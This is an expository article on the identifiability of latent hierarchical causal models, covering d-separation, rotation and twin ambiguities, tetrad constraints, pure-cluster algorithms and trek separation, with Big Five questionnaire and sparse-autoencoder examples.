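# Identifiability of latent hierarchical causal models

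## What it means to recover hidden causes arranged in levels

In a latent hierarchical causal model, hidden causes explain the variables in a data set, and further hidden causes explain at least some of those hidden causes. Such models appear in psychology, educational testing and the study of neural networks. The hidden structure is identifiable when the probability distribution of the recorded variables determines it, up to some stated ambiguity such as the names of the hidden variables. Identifiability theory studies the conditions under which this holds.

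A personality questionnaire is a manageable example of the problem. The Big Five test asks people to rate statements such as "I am the life of the party" and "I am quiet around strangers" on a five-point scale (wording from *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables*, 2023). Psychologists read the answers as effects of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a data set with ten statements per trait and nearly 20,000 complete responses.

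Some psychologists add a level above the traits. *Who Benefits Most* computes two "meta-traits": plasticity, from the variance shared by openness and extraversion, and stability, from the variance shared by conscientiousness, agreeableness and reversed neuroticism. Shared variance is only a statistical summary, but DeYoung (2013), in *The neuromodulator of exploration*, proposed a cause behind plasticity, the overall level of dopamine in the brain. On that reading, plasticity influences openness and extraversion, and these traits influence the answers, which are the only variables in the data.

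Kong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models*, tried to infer the hierarchy from such a table, using six questions per trait. Their procedure first grouped the questions by intended trait, then placed conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism close together at the next level. These are the three components of stability, so the match is encouraging, but the true structure of personality is not known and the graph cannot be checked against it. Zheng and colleagues warn that a hidden node found this way may instead mix several groups of questions, reflect a style of answering, or come from the method's assumptions.

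### Equations, graphs and independence

The usual formal tool is a structural equation model: a list of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) writes this as $X_i = f_i(PA(X_i), U_i)$, where $PA(X_i)$ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of $X_i$, and the noise $U_i$ stands for every influence that the model omits. In the linear case, with $P$ for plasticity, $E$ for extraversion, $O$ for openness and $x_1, x_2, x_3$ for three answers, part of the questionnaire becomes

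$$E = aP + \varepsilon_E, \quad O = bP + \varepsilon_O, \quad x_1 = c_1E + \varepsilon_1, \quad x_2 = c_2E + \varepsilon_2, \quad x_3 = c_3O + \varepsilon_3,$$

with all the noise terms independent of one another and of $P$. These are causal claims as well as statistical ones. If someone could set a person's extraversion from outside, a constant would replace the first equation and the others would stay as they are.

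Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child represents the equations as a directed acyclic graph, where "acyclic" means that no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The observed variables (some papers write "measured"), $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, are those whose values are in the data. The latent variables $E$, $O$ and $P$ affect the data but are not recorded in it. The graph is a latent hierarchy because $P$ has only latent children.

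The answer $x_1$ is a pure child of $E$, because $E$ is its only parent. It would not be one if neuroticism also affected it, as neuroticism plausibly does for "I feel comfortable around people". *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (2022) extends the term to sets, so a pure child of $\{L_2, L_3\}$ has those two parents and no others. Much of the theory depends on pure children, because each one reflects only a single hidden cause or a single set of them.

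A criterion called d-separation links the graph to probabilities. It rests on what happens at the middle variable of three:

- In a chain, $P \to E \to x_1$, the outer variables are dependent. They become independent once the value of $E$ is given.
- In a fork, $x_1 \leftarrow E \to x_2$, the same holds. Two answers go together because one trait drives both, and among people with exactly equal extraversion the association disappears.
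- In a collider, $E \to x \leftarrow N$, where $N$ is neuroticism, the pattern reverses. The two causes may be independent in the population, yet among people who report discomfort around others, a person known to be extraverted is more likely to be neurotic.

A set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of some chain or fork on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. The set d-separates two variables when it blocks every path between them. If the noise terms are independent, the Markov condition holds, meaning that every d-separation in the graph implies a conditional independence in the data.

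Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data comes from the graph. It can fail when causal effects cancel. Suppose $X$ affects $Z$ directly with strength $c$, and also through $Y$ with strengths $a$ and $b$. The total effect is $ab + c$, so if $c = -ab$, $X$ and $Z$ are independent even though two causal paths connect them. For linear models, the coefficient values that produce exact cancellations have measure zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, which is why most researchers accept the assumption. Near-cancellations do not have measure zero, and a finite sample may not distinguish them from exact ones. The work on rank constraints needs a parallel assumption for covariance matrices, that any unexpectedly low rank in a matrix block comes from the graph and not from a coincidence of coefficients.

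Even with faithfulness, independences rarely identify a single graph. The chain $X \to Y \to Z$, its reversal $X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow Z$ and the fork $X \leftarrow Y \to Z$ all imply only that $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$. They form a Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. If there are no hidden common causes, the collider $X \to Y \leftarrow Z$ is the only graph in its class. In the questionnaire, this ambiguity affects which variable belongs at the top level. The graph $E \leftarrow P \to O$, with plasticity on top, is equivalent to $E \to P \to O$, in which extraversion causes plasticity and plasticity causes openness. The 2023 analysis of the Big Five data therefore used one method to find the equivalence class and a second, which relies on non-Gaussian noise, to direct the arrows between hidden variables.

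Hidden variables add a further obstacle because we cannot condition on them. $E$ d-separates $x_1$ from $x_2$, but we cannot hold $E$ constant because it was not recorded. Every pair of answers below $P$ is dependent, and in general stays dependent whichever other answers we condition on, so a search for conditional independences in the table would find none. Theorems about latent hierarchies have to use other properties of the data's distribution, such as the ranks of covariance matrices, the shape of the noise, or the number of distinct components in a mixture.

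### The graph and the variables

Kong and colleagues distinguish two goals. Structure identification means recovering the edges, that is, which answers share a hidden parent and how the hidden parents relate. Latent-variable identification means recovering the hidden variables as functions of the data, so that one could compute a respondent's extraversion.

Recovering the causal graph does not guarantee recovering the values of the latent variables. Suppose a person's fifty answers depend linearly on five traits and fifty separate noise terms. Fifty numbers cannot determine fifty-five unknowns, so the person's traits can only be estimated, even if the graph is known perfectly. Theorems showing that nonlinear latent variables can be recovered therefore usually assume that the observed variables jointly preserve the hidden information.

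*On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (Lee and Gu, 2025) starts from the strictest form of identifiability, in which different settings of a model's parameters never give the same distribution of observed variables. This definition concerns the exact distribution, as if the sample were infinite. Models with latent variables never fully meet it, so each theorem holds only up to a stated ambiguity.

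Relabelling is the mildest ambiguity. The data cannot show whether extraversion is hidden variable number one or number two, so *Differentiable Causal Discovery For Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (2024) seeks to recover the graph only up to such renumbering. The values of a discrete latent variable can also be relabelled. Lee and Gu allow the 0 and 1 of a binary variable to be swapped, and a theorem in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) recovers textual concepts up to a relabelling of their states. Because of this ambiguity, a person has to supply the name "extraversion".

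A continuous latent variable $z$ is usually recovered only up to an invertible map, meaning that the method returns $\hat z = h(z)$ for some unknown invertible $h$. The estimate might be $z^3$ or $-z$. If $z$ is extraversion, two equally extraverted people still get equal scores. If $h$ is also continuous, the scores preserve the ranking of people, though possibly reversed, but the distances between scores are still not meaningful.

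With several latent variables it matters whether the map acts on each one singly. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, define component-wise identifiability by the condition

$$\hat Z_i = h_i\big(Z_{\pi(i)}\big) \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\pi$ is a permutation and each $h_i$ is invertible. Every estimated variable then corresponds to one true variable. Block-wise identifiability guarantees only that a group of estimates is an invertible function of a group of true variables. The pair $(E+O,\ E-O)$ is such a function of $(E, O)$. It loses no information, and yet neither coordinate is a trait, and anyone who changed the first while holding the second fixed would change both traits at once. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a visual case, in which the concepts "eyes" and "nose" end up mixed in one subspace and a method can no longer transfer either of them alone.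 The 2023 theorem on nonlinear hierarchies combines the two grades. Its hidden variables may be vectors; it separates one vector from another but leaves the coordinates inside each vector mixed.

### Why assumptions are unavoidable

Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2021) write in *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles* that "without assumptions, identifiability is impossible". For example, a single hidden variable $H$ can reproduce any distribution of questionnaire answers exactly. $H$ has one state for each possible completed answer sheet, with the probability that the sheet has in the data, and every answer copies its entry from $H$. The answers are then independent given $H$, as a common cause requires. Because this construction fits any other distribution just as well, its fit is no evidence that the model is correct.

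The upper levels of a hierarchy are even harder to recover. Plasticity ($P$) affects the answers only through the traits $E$ and $O$, so a model that drops $P$ and specifies the joint distribution of $E$ and $O$ directly gives exactly the same likelihood. Lee and Gu conclude that hierarchical structure cannot be recovered at all in their setting, which places no restriction on the form of the equations, and they require every latent variable to have an observed child.

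Linearity alone is not enough to identify the hidden causes. If $P$, $E$ and $O$ all have variance 1, and $P$ is connected only to $E$ and $O$, the only evidence of $P$ is the covariance $ab$ between them. Infinitely many pairs of $a$ and $b$ give the same covariance, and so does a model with a direct arrow from $E$ to $O$ and no plasticity. Linear theory can locate a hidden cause at the top only if it has more children or other neighbours.

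### Two factors that rotate

Two further failures recur throughout the subject, and the simpler one can occur with only two hidden variables. Let $f = (f_1, f_2)$ be independent Gaussian (bell-curve) factors with variance 1, and let the answers be $x = Gf + \varepsilon$. Each row of the matrix $G$ shows how strongly the factors affect one answer, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Psi$. The answers then have covariance matrix $GG^\top + \Psi$. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) uses as an example the version without noise, where the covariance is $GG^\top$.

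Now take any rotation matrix $R$, so that $RR^\top = I$, and define new factors $f' = R^\top f$ and new strengths $G' = GR$. The new factors are again independent Gaussians with variance 1, and

$$G'G'^\top = GRR^\top G^\top = GG^\top.$$

Mean and covariance fix a Gaussian distribution completely, so no quantity of data can separate the two models.

For example, suppose two answers depend only on $f_1$ and two only on $f_2$, each with strength 1. Answers in the same pair have covariance 1, and answers in different pairs have covariance 0. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(f_2-f_1)/\sqrt2$. Each of the four answers now depends on both factors, with strengths of size $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, but the covariances do not change. If $f_1$ was extraversion and $f_2$ was openness, the first rotated factor is a mix of the two, something like sociable curiosity, and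 the second is how far openness exceeds extraversion.

Faithfulness excludes the rotated model here, because the zero covariance between pairs comes from a cancellation, $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12$, which the assumption forbids. But when every answer already depends on both factors, there is usually no zero covariance, so faithfulness excludes neither the original model nor the rotated one. Two other restrictions rule out more rotations. If each answer must have a single hidden parent, as in the first version, the only rotations and reflections that preserve the pattern are swaps and changes of sign, which amount to relabelling. If the factors are independent but not Gaussian, mixing them makes them dependent, so the rotated model no longer fits.

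### Two latent variables that merge into one

The other failure does not depend on Gaussian distributions or linearity. If two binary latent variables $H_1$ and $H_2$ have exactly the same observed children, a single variable $H_0$ can replace them without changing the distribution of the data. Its four states are the pairs $(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1)$ with their original probabilities, and the children respond to each state as they did to the pair, so every term in the sum that gives the distribution stays the same. Kivva and colleagues use this replacement, and its reverse, to show why the number of latent variables cannot be determined without further assumptions.

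A hidden variable $H_0$ with four states can be split into two binary variables, and the way its states are assigned determines whether those variables are dependent. Suppose the four states have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. If they are assigned in that order to the pairs $(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1)$, the binary variables are strongly dependent: each equals 0 half the time, but both equal 0 with probability 0.4 instead of 0.25. If the two states of probability 0.4 are assigned to $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the other two to $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the variables are exactly independent, since $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ and $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. Both assignments produce the same data, but only the first requires a causal connection between the hidden variables.

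Kivva and colleagues rule out the problem with two assumptions. "No twins" means that no two latent variables have the same observed children. "Maximality" means that no latent variable can be split further without breaking the model or creating twins, so the most finely divided graph that fits is taken as the true one. Lee and Gu need neither assumption because they assume that every latent variable is binary, which rules out the four-state $H_0$. If each latent variable has a pure child, the two also cannot be twins. If none of these conditions holds, the pair may still be recoverable as a block.

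### Concepts in network activations

The same questions arise in the study of neural networks. A transformer, the type of network used in current language models, handles text in pieces called tokens, and its residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite such a vector $r$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), it computes feature strengths $a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,r + b_{enc})$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as $\hat r = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$. Researchers would like to treat the features as the network's concepts, with general ones such as "bicycle" connected to details such as wheels and handlebars, and to steer the network by changing them. But Squires and Ravikumar point to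 evidence that the same SAE, trained on the same data from different random starting points, can learn very different features, so that the same intended change to a concept alters the network in different ways. This is an identifiability problem in which activations such as $r$ are the observed variables and concepts are the latent ones. A theorem whose assumptions held for activations would establish which concepts, and which connections between them, must be the same for every successful method.

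## One hidden cause per group of measurements: the tetrad test

Conditional independence among the answers cannot reveal a hidden trait, but covariances sometimes can. If the trait is all that connects the answers, and each answer depends on it linearly, their covariances satisfy exact equations that each involve four variables, hence the name tetrad. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who argued that one general ability underlies scores on very different mental tests, studied these equations early in the twentieth century. Dai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, date the basic four-variable structure to a paper he published in 1914.

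In the 1980s Clark Glymour and colleagues built TETRAD, a program that searches for causal structures behind a table of correlations. *An overview of structural equation modeling* describes the project as a return to the ideas of Spearman and others. A few years later Bollen and Ting used the same tetrad equations to test models that researchers had specified in advance, according to *Model Evaluation in Generalized Structured Component Analysis Using Confirmatory Tetrad Analysis*. Inferring a common cause from the equations is much harder than showing that a common cause implies them. In *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models*, Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2006) worked out when the inference is sound.

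### Three products of covariances

Let four observed variables have one latent cause $L$ with variance $\sigma_L^2$:

$$X_i = \lambda_i L + \varepsilon_i, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3, 4.$$

The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is the loading of $X_i$, and the noise terms are independent of $L$ and of one another. The noise therefore contributes nothing to the covariance between two different variables, which is $\sigma_{ij} = \lambda_i\lambda_j\sigma_L^2$. There are three ways to divide four variables into two pairs, and all three give the same product:

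$$\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34} = \sigma_{13}\sigma_{24} = \sigma_{14}\sigma_{23} = \lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4\,\sigma_L^4.$$

This gives three equations between pairs of products, and any two of the equations imply the third. Researchers usually write each equation as a difference equal to zero, such as $\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24} - \sigma_{14}\sigma_{23} = 0$, and say that the tetrad vanishes. The variables need not be Gaussian. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) requires only that, given $L$, they be independent and have expected values linear in $L$.

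The difference above is the determinant of the block of the covariance matrix with rows 1 and 2 and columns 3 and 4. When it is zero, the block has rank 1 instead of 2. Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma (2010) extended this rank condition to blocks of any size in *Trek Separation for Gaussian Graphical Models*.

Suppose the loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and every variable, including $L$, has variance 1. Then $\sigma_{12} = 0.72$ and $\sigma_{34} = 0.42$, and their product is 0.3024. The other two products are $0.63 \times 0.48$ and $0.54 \times 0.56$, which are also 0.3024.

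Now let $X_1$ and $X_2$ measure one latent variable and $X_3$ and $X_4$ another, and let the two latent variables have a correlation of 0.5. The covariances within each pair stay the same, while the four covariances across the pairs are halved. The first product is still 0.3024, but each of the other two contains two halved covariances, so it falls to a quarter of its old value, which is 0.0756. Only the difference between these two equal products vanishes, and this shows which variables measure the same latent variable.

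| Hidden structure | $\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34}$ | $\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24}$ | $\sigma_{14}\sigma_{23}$ | Vanishing tetrads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause of all four | 0.3024 | 0.3024 | 0.3024 | 3 |
| One cause of $X_1, X_2$ and another of $X_3, X_4$ | 0.3024 | 0.0756 | 0.0756 | 1 |
| One cause of $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and another of $X_4$ | 0.1512 | 0.1512 | 0.1512 | 3 |

In the last row, only $X_4$ measures the second latent variable. Every product then contains exactly one halved covariance, so all three products remain equal. Four variables are therefore too few to establish that they share a parent.

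### From equations to clusters

Silva and colleagues look for a pure measurement model, in which every observed variable has exactly one latent parent and no observed parent. The latent variables may influence one another in any acyclic pattern. A questionnaire item breaks purity if two traits affect it, or if its answer influences the answer to another item.

Their theorems assume the Markov condition, faithfulness and linear equations, and that no observed variable causes a latent one. Under these assumptions, they prove a converse to the derivation above. If all three tetrads vanish and all four variables are correlated, a single variable in the graph d-separates the four from one another. Partial correlations can show whether any observed variable does this. If none does, the separating variable must be latent. It need not be the parent of all four, as the last row of the table shows.

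To find out which items do not share a parent, Silva and colleagues use six at a time. Take three items $x_1, x_2, x_3$ for extraversion and three items $y_1, y_2, y_3$ for openness, each set with loadings 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and let the traits correlate at 0.5. All three tetrads vanish for $\{x_1, x_2, x_3, y_1\}$ and for $\{x_1, y_1, y_2, y_3\}$, since each is a three-to-one split. If $x_1$ and $y_1$ had a common parent, that parent would have to d-separate both sets. It would then also separate $x_1$ and $y_1$ from $x_2$ and $y_2$, which would force

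$$\sigma_{x_1x_2}\,\sigma_{y_1y_2} = \sigma_{x_1y_2}\,\sigma_{x_2y_1}.$$

But the left side is $0.72 \times 0.72 = 0.5184$ and the right side is $0.36 \times 0.36 = 0.1296$, so $x_1$ and $y_1$ have no common parent. Two more rules cover cases where extra hidden causes disturb some of these tetrads.

The full procedure, BuildPureClusters, applies the rules as follows:

1. Link every pair of items, then remove the link between any two that are uncorrelated, or uncorrelated given a third item.
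2. Remove the link between any two items that one of the rules shows to have no common parent.
3. Find the largest sets of items that are still all linked to one another, and give each set a latent parent.
4. Discard items that fall into more than one set. If two items never appear together in a foursome with three vanishing tetrads, one may influence the other, so discard one of them.
5. Check that any three items from one cluster give three vanishing tetrads with any fourth item that remains, and discard an item wherever this fails. Drop clusters with fewer than three items.

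Given the exact covariance matrix, each latent variable in the output corresponds to a different latent variable in the true graph, which d-separates its items from all the other retained items and from the other recovered latent variables. The theorem allows one exception in any set of mutually correlated items. For example, an item that measures a cause of extraversion rather than extraversion itself can enter the extraversion cluster, because extraversion still separates it from the items there. Two such items would share a parent of their own, which would be detectable from the two-and-two pattern.

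The guarantee for real samples is pointwise consistency, meaning that the output converges to the correct answer as the sample grows. It sets no bound on the error at any particular sample size.

### Pure triples and the need for three children

FindOneFactorClusters, which Kummerfeld and Ramsey (2016) introduced in *Causal clustering for 1-factor measurement models*, starts with the check that BuildPureClusters runs last. As Wang (2020) explains in *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types*, the algorithm first looks for pure triples, which are sets of three items whose tetrads with any fourth item all vanish. It merges overlapping triples into clusters, outputs the largest cluster, deletes every cluster that shares an item with it, and repeats with what is left.

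In the six-item example, $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ passes with any openness item. The triple $\{x_1, x_2, y_1\}$ passes with $x_3$ but fails with $y_2$, because the four items then split two and two between the clusters. The only pure triples are therefore the two correct clusters. Kummerfeld and Ramsey's proofs of correctness do not require the relations among the latent variables to be linear, or even acyclic.

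The example also shows why each latent variable needs three pure observed children. If extraversion had only $x_1$ and $x_2$, every triple containing both would include an item from another cluster, and after adding a second item from that cluster, the tetrad equalities would no longer all hold. An earlier procedure by Silva, Scheines and colleagues, in *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2003, reposted in 2012), assumed that every latent variable in the true graph had three such children. BuildPureClusters drops that assumption, but its output omits latent variables with too few pure children. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) replaces the tetrad tests with a score for comparing whole graphs, but its method for models of this kind still assumes one latent parent per item and at least three items per latent variable.

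### Performance on simulated and real questionnaires

Silva and colleagues compared BuildPureClusters with factor analysis on nine simulated models, drawing ten samples of each size from each model. The most complex had four latent variables with six items each, half of them impure. With 1,000 observations, factor analysis attached 77% of items to the wrong latent variable, while BuildPureClusters attached none to the wrong one. Factor analysis also produced many latent variables that did not exist. Recovering the connections among the latent variables was harder. In the same model, the search that followed BuildPureClusters added at least one false connection in five of the ten samples of 200 observations, and in three of the ten samples of 10,000. The simulated data were linear and Gaussian, so these results do not test the assumptions.

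Real questionnaires provide a rougher test. In a survey of test anxiety among 335 students in British Columbia, earlier researchers had used factor analysis to divide 15 of the 20 items between "emotionality" and "worry". BuildPureClusters kept 12 items. It largely reproduced the emotionality group but split worry in two, and a statistical test firmly rejected a model that merged the two halves. However, Silva and colleagues allowed one cluster to have fewer than three items, so their theorem does not cover this analysis. In a second study, on stress, depression and religious coping, the procedure kept 12 of 61 items and grouped them in line with the questionnaire's design. The resulting model passed a test of fit that the original model had failed, though with 127 respondents the test had limited power to detect errors.

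Questionnaire answers are also discrete, so they cannot be exactly linear in a continuous trait. Wang shows that the tetrads are still exactly zero when four binary items have a single binary cause, but generally not when the cause is continuous and two or more items are binary. The error can be small, though. If each item is a standard Gaussian variable cut at its median, the covariance between two items is $\arcsin(\rho)/2\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation before cutting. This is nearly proportional to $\rho$ unless $\rho$ is large. Cutting the four variables of the first example this way makes their three products differ by less than 3%, while the products for the two-and-two split still differ by more than a factor of four. The approximation gets worse when correlations are strong and the cuts lie far from the median.

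### What the tetrads leave open

In the personality hierarchy, plasticity has no questionnaire items of its own. The clustering procedures can find extraversion and openness and show that they are correlated, but they create no cluster for plasticity. Later methods based on rank constraints recover some latent variables that have no observed children.

Deciding whether some choice of discarded items would leave every latent variable with three pure ones is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. BuildPureClusters avoids this problem by accepting a smaller output. Silva and colleagues concede that their procedure has no practical value where nearly every measurement reflects most of the hidden causes, as when several microphones record the same group of speakers. Other work relaxes the purity requirement. *Causal Clustering for 2-Factor Measurement Models* (Kummerfeld,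 Ramsey and colleagues, 2014) treats items with two latent parents, and *Measuring Latent Causal Structure* (2010) builds on pure submodels to infer impure ones.

Closely related traits are hard to separate even with pure items. If the two latent variables in the two-and-two example correlate at $\rho$, the smaller products equal $0.3024\rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.95 they are 0.273, about 10% below the largest product. *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* describes an extreme case in which a single factor accounts for all the covariances among the items of two causally related factors. It is then impossible to tell from data collected at one point in time whether there are two factors or one.

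Vanishing tetrads also don't prove that a common cause exists if the sample is selected. Dai and colleagues show that four independent Gaussian variables satisfy all three equations when the data include only cases where a weighted sum of the variables falls within some range. Suppose a school admits applicants whose total score on four independent skills lies in a fixed interval. Among those admitted, someone strong in one skill tends to be weaker in the others, so all six covariances are negative. A single common cause could not produce these signs, because $\lambda_1\lambda_2$, $\lambda_1\lambda_3$ and $\lambda_2\lambda_3$ cannot all be negative. If the school instead admitted only applicants with the highest and lowest totals, the covariances would be positive and would exactly match those produced by a common cause.

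Once the clusters are correct, the same kind of equation can test independence between the latent variables. Let $x$ measure extraversion, $y$ openness, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ neuroticism. If all the traits have variance 1, the loadings cancel from

$$\sigma_{xy}\,\sigma_{n_1n_2} = \sigma_{xn_2}\,\sigma_{n_1y},$$

leaving $\rho_{EO} = \rho_{EN}\,\rho_{NO}$. In a linear Gaussian model this holds exactly when extraversion and openness are independent given neuroticism. With correlations of 0.5 between extraversion and neuroticism, 0.6 between neuroticism and openness, and 0.3 between extraversion and openness, the data fit both chains through neuroticism and the fork from it equally well. Covariances cannot choose among these graphs in a linear Gaussian model, so Silva and colleagues recover the graph among the latent variables only up to its Markov equivalence class.

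## Trek separation: what the rank of a covariance matrix says about a graph

The tetrad tests work when each answer reflects a single trait. If every answer reflects both extraversion and neuroticism, the 2 by 2 determinants behind those tests are usually not zero, but larger determinants can still be. Sullivant and colleagues found the graphical rule for which determinants, of any size, must be zero.

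### Treks and covariances

A trek between two variables $i$ and $j$ is a pair of directed paths that start at the same variable, called the top of the trek. The path $P_1$ leads to $i$, and $P_2$ leads to $j$. Either path may consist of a single variable, so an arrow $i \to j$ is a trek with $i$ at the top. In the personality hierarchy, $x_1 \leftarrow E \leftarrow P \to O \to x_3$ is a trek with plasticity at the top. The path $E \to x \leftarrow N$ is not a trek, because its arrows meet at $x$ instead of leaving a common source.

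In a linear model with independent noise, each trek adds one term to the covariance of its endpoints:

$$\sigma_{ij} = \sum_{(P_1,P_2)} \phi_{\text{top}}\;\lambda^{P_1}\lambda^{P_2}.$$

Here $\lambda^{P}$ is the product of the coefficients along the path $P$, and $\phi_{\text{top}}$ is the variance of the top variable's noise. Only one trek joins $x_1$ to $x_3$, so with the coefficients used earlier their covariance is $abc_1c_3\phi_P$. Two treks join $x_1$ to $x_2$, one with $E$ at the top and one with $P$ at the top that passes through $E$ on both sides. Their terms sum to $c_1c_2(\phi_E + a^2\phi_P)$, which is $c_1c_2$ times the variance of extraversion.

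### The theorem

Let $A$ and $B$ be sets of variables, and let $\Sigma_{A,B}$ be the block of the covariance matrix with rows $A$ and columns $B$. Now choose two blocking sets, $C_A$ and $C_B$. $C_A$ blocks a trek between the two groups if it includes some variable on the path that leads to $A$, and $C_B$ blocks one if it includes some variable on the path that leads to $B$. When the two sets together block every such trek, the pair $(C_A, C_B)$ t-separates $A$ from $B$. The four sets may overlap. Sullivant and colleagues proved that

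$$\operatorname{rank}\Sigma_{A,B} \;\le\; \min\{|C_A| + |C_B| : (C_A, C_B)\ \text{t-separates}\ A\ \text{from}\ B\}$$

for all coefficients and noise variances, with equality for generic ones. "Generic" excludes only a set of measure zero, on which certain polynomials in the parameters happen to vanish. The pairs $(A, \emptyset)$ and $(\emptyset, B)$ always t-separate, so the theorem is informative only when some smaller pair does too. The original paper assumes Gaussian variables, but covariances depend only on the coefficients and the noise variances, and *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) states the theorem for any linear model with independent noise.

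The proof starts from the factorisation $\Sigma = \Lambda^{-\top}\Phi\Lambda^{-1}$. The matrix $\Phi$ is diagonal and contains the noise variances, and $\Lambda$ is the identity matrix minus the matrix of coefficients. The entry of $\Lambda^{-1}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the sum of $\lambda^P$ over all directed paths from $i$ to $j$. If $A$ and $B$ both have $k$ members, the Cauchy–Binet formula for the determinant of a product gives

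$$\det\Sigma_{A,B} = \sum_{S} \phi_S\,\det(\Lambda^{-1})_{S,A}\,\det(\Lambda^{-1})_{S,B},$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of $k$ variables and $\phi_S$ is the product of their noise variances. Different sets have different products $\phi_S$, so the terms cannot cancel one another. The determinant is zero for all parameters only if every term is.

Each smaller determinant is a signed sum over systems of $k$ directed paths from $S$ to $A$ (or to $B$). If two paths in a system meet, swapping their parts after the meeting point gives another system with the same product of coefficients and the opposite sign, so the two systems cancel. Only systems of paths with no variable in common remain, by a lemma of Gessel, Viennot and Lindström. The determinant of $\Sigma_{A,B}$ is therefore identically zero unless $k$ treks connect $A$ to $B$ with no two sharing a variable on the $A$ side and no two sharing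 one on the $B$ side.

The last step uses Menger's theorem, which equates the largest number of paths through a network that share no points with the smallest number of points that block every path. Sullivant and colleagues apply it to a network made of two copies of the graph. A trek goes from $A$ up to its top in the first copy, where the arrows are reversed, then moves to the second copy and goes down to $B$. The blocking points in the first copy form $C_A$, and those in the second form $C_B$. For blocks of other shapes, the rank is the size of the largest square submatrix with a nonzero determinant.

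### Two hidden causes of six answers

Suppose extraversion and neuroticism are independent with variance 1, and both affect all six answers $x_1, x_2, x_3, y_1, y_2, y_3$. Let the loadings on the two traits be $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ for the $x$ items and $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,3)$ for the $y$ items. Then

$$\Sigma_{x,y} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\1&1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&5&5\\2&3&4\\3&4&7\end{pmatrix}.$$

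The first row equals three times the second minus the third, so the determinant is zero. None of the nine 2 by 2 determinants in the block is zero, so its rank is 2. This agrees with the theorem, since $(\{E,N\}, \emptyset)$ t-separates the two groups and no single variable does. *Calculation of Entailed Rank Constraints in Partially Non-Linear and Cyclic Models* (Spirtes, 2013) calls the vanishing of a 3 by 3 determinant a sextad constraint.

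### A constraint that d-separation misses

Treks also explain why some determinants are zero even when no single conditional independence implies it. Suppose a school assigns study reminders and small payments at random. Both affect how many hours students study, and hours affect the exam mark. Motivation, which nobody records, affects both hours and the mark.

Let the coefficients be 2 from reminders to hours, 1 from payments to hours and 0.5 from hours to the mark, and let reminders and payments have variance 1. Reminders then have covariance 2 with hours and 1 with the mark, and payments have covariance 1 with hours and 0.5 with the mark. The determinant of this covariance matrix is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 1 = 0$. Motivation doesn't affect it, because no trek joins motivation to either random assignment. Every trek from the assignments to hours or the mark has hours on its second path,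 so $(\emptyset, \{\text{hours}\})$ t-separates them and the rank is 1.

But hours does not d-separate reminders from the mark. It is a collider between reminders and motivation, so among students who study equally long, those who received reminders tend to be less motivated. The only independence among the four recorded variables is between reminders and payments, and it does not imply that the determinant vanishes. Sullivant and colleagues use a five-variable graph of this kind and call the variable in the position of hours a choke point.

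### Conditional independence as a special case

For Gaussian variables, $A$ is independent of $B$ given $C$ exactly when the block with rows $A \cup C$ and columns $B \cup C$ has rank $|C|$. With one variable in each set, this condition is

$$\sigma_{ab}\,\sigma_{cc} - \sigma_{ac}\,\sigma_{cb} = 0,$$

which is the usual requirement that the partial covariance of $a$ and $b$ given $c$ be zero.

$C$ d-separates $A$ from $B$ exactly when $C$ can be divided into two parts $(C_A, C_B)$ that t-separate $A \cup C$ from $B \cup C$. Each member of $C$ is in both of these sets and forms a trek by itself, so it must appear in at least one part. For the chain $a \to c \to b$, placing $c$ in $C_B$ blocks every trek. For the collider $a \to c \leftarrow b$, the trek from $a$ to $c$ requires $c$ in $C_B$, and the trek from $c$ to $b$ requires it in $C_A$. The two parts then have total size 2, which exceeds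 $|C| = 1$, so $a$ and $b$ are dependent given $c$, and the special treatment of colliders in d-separation follows from this count.

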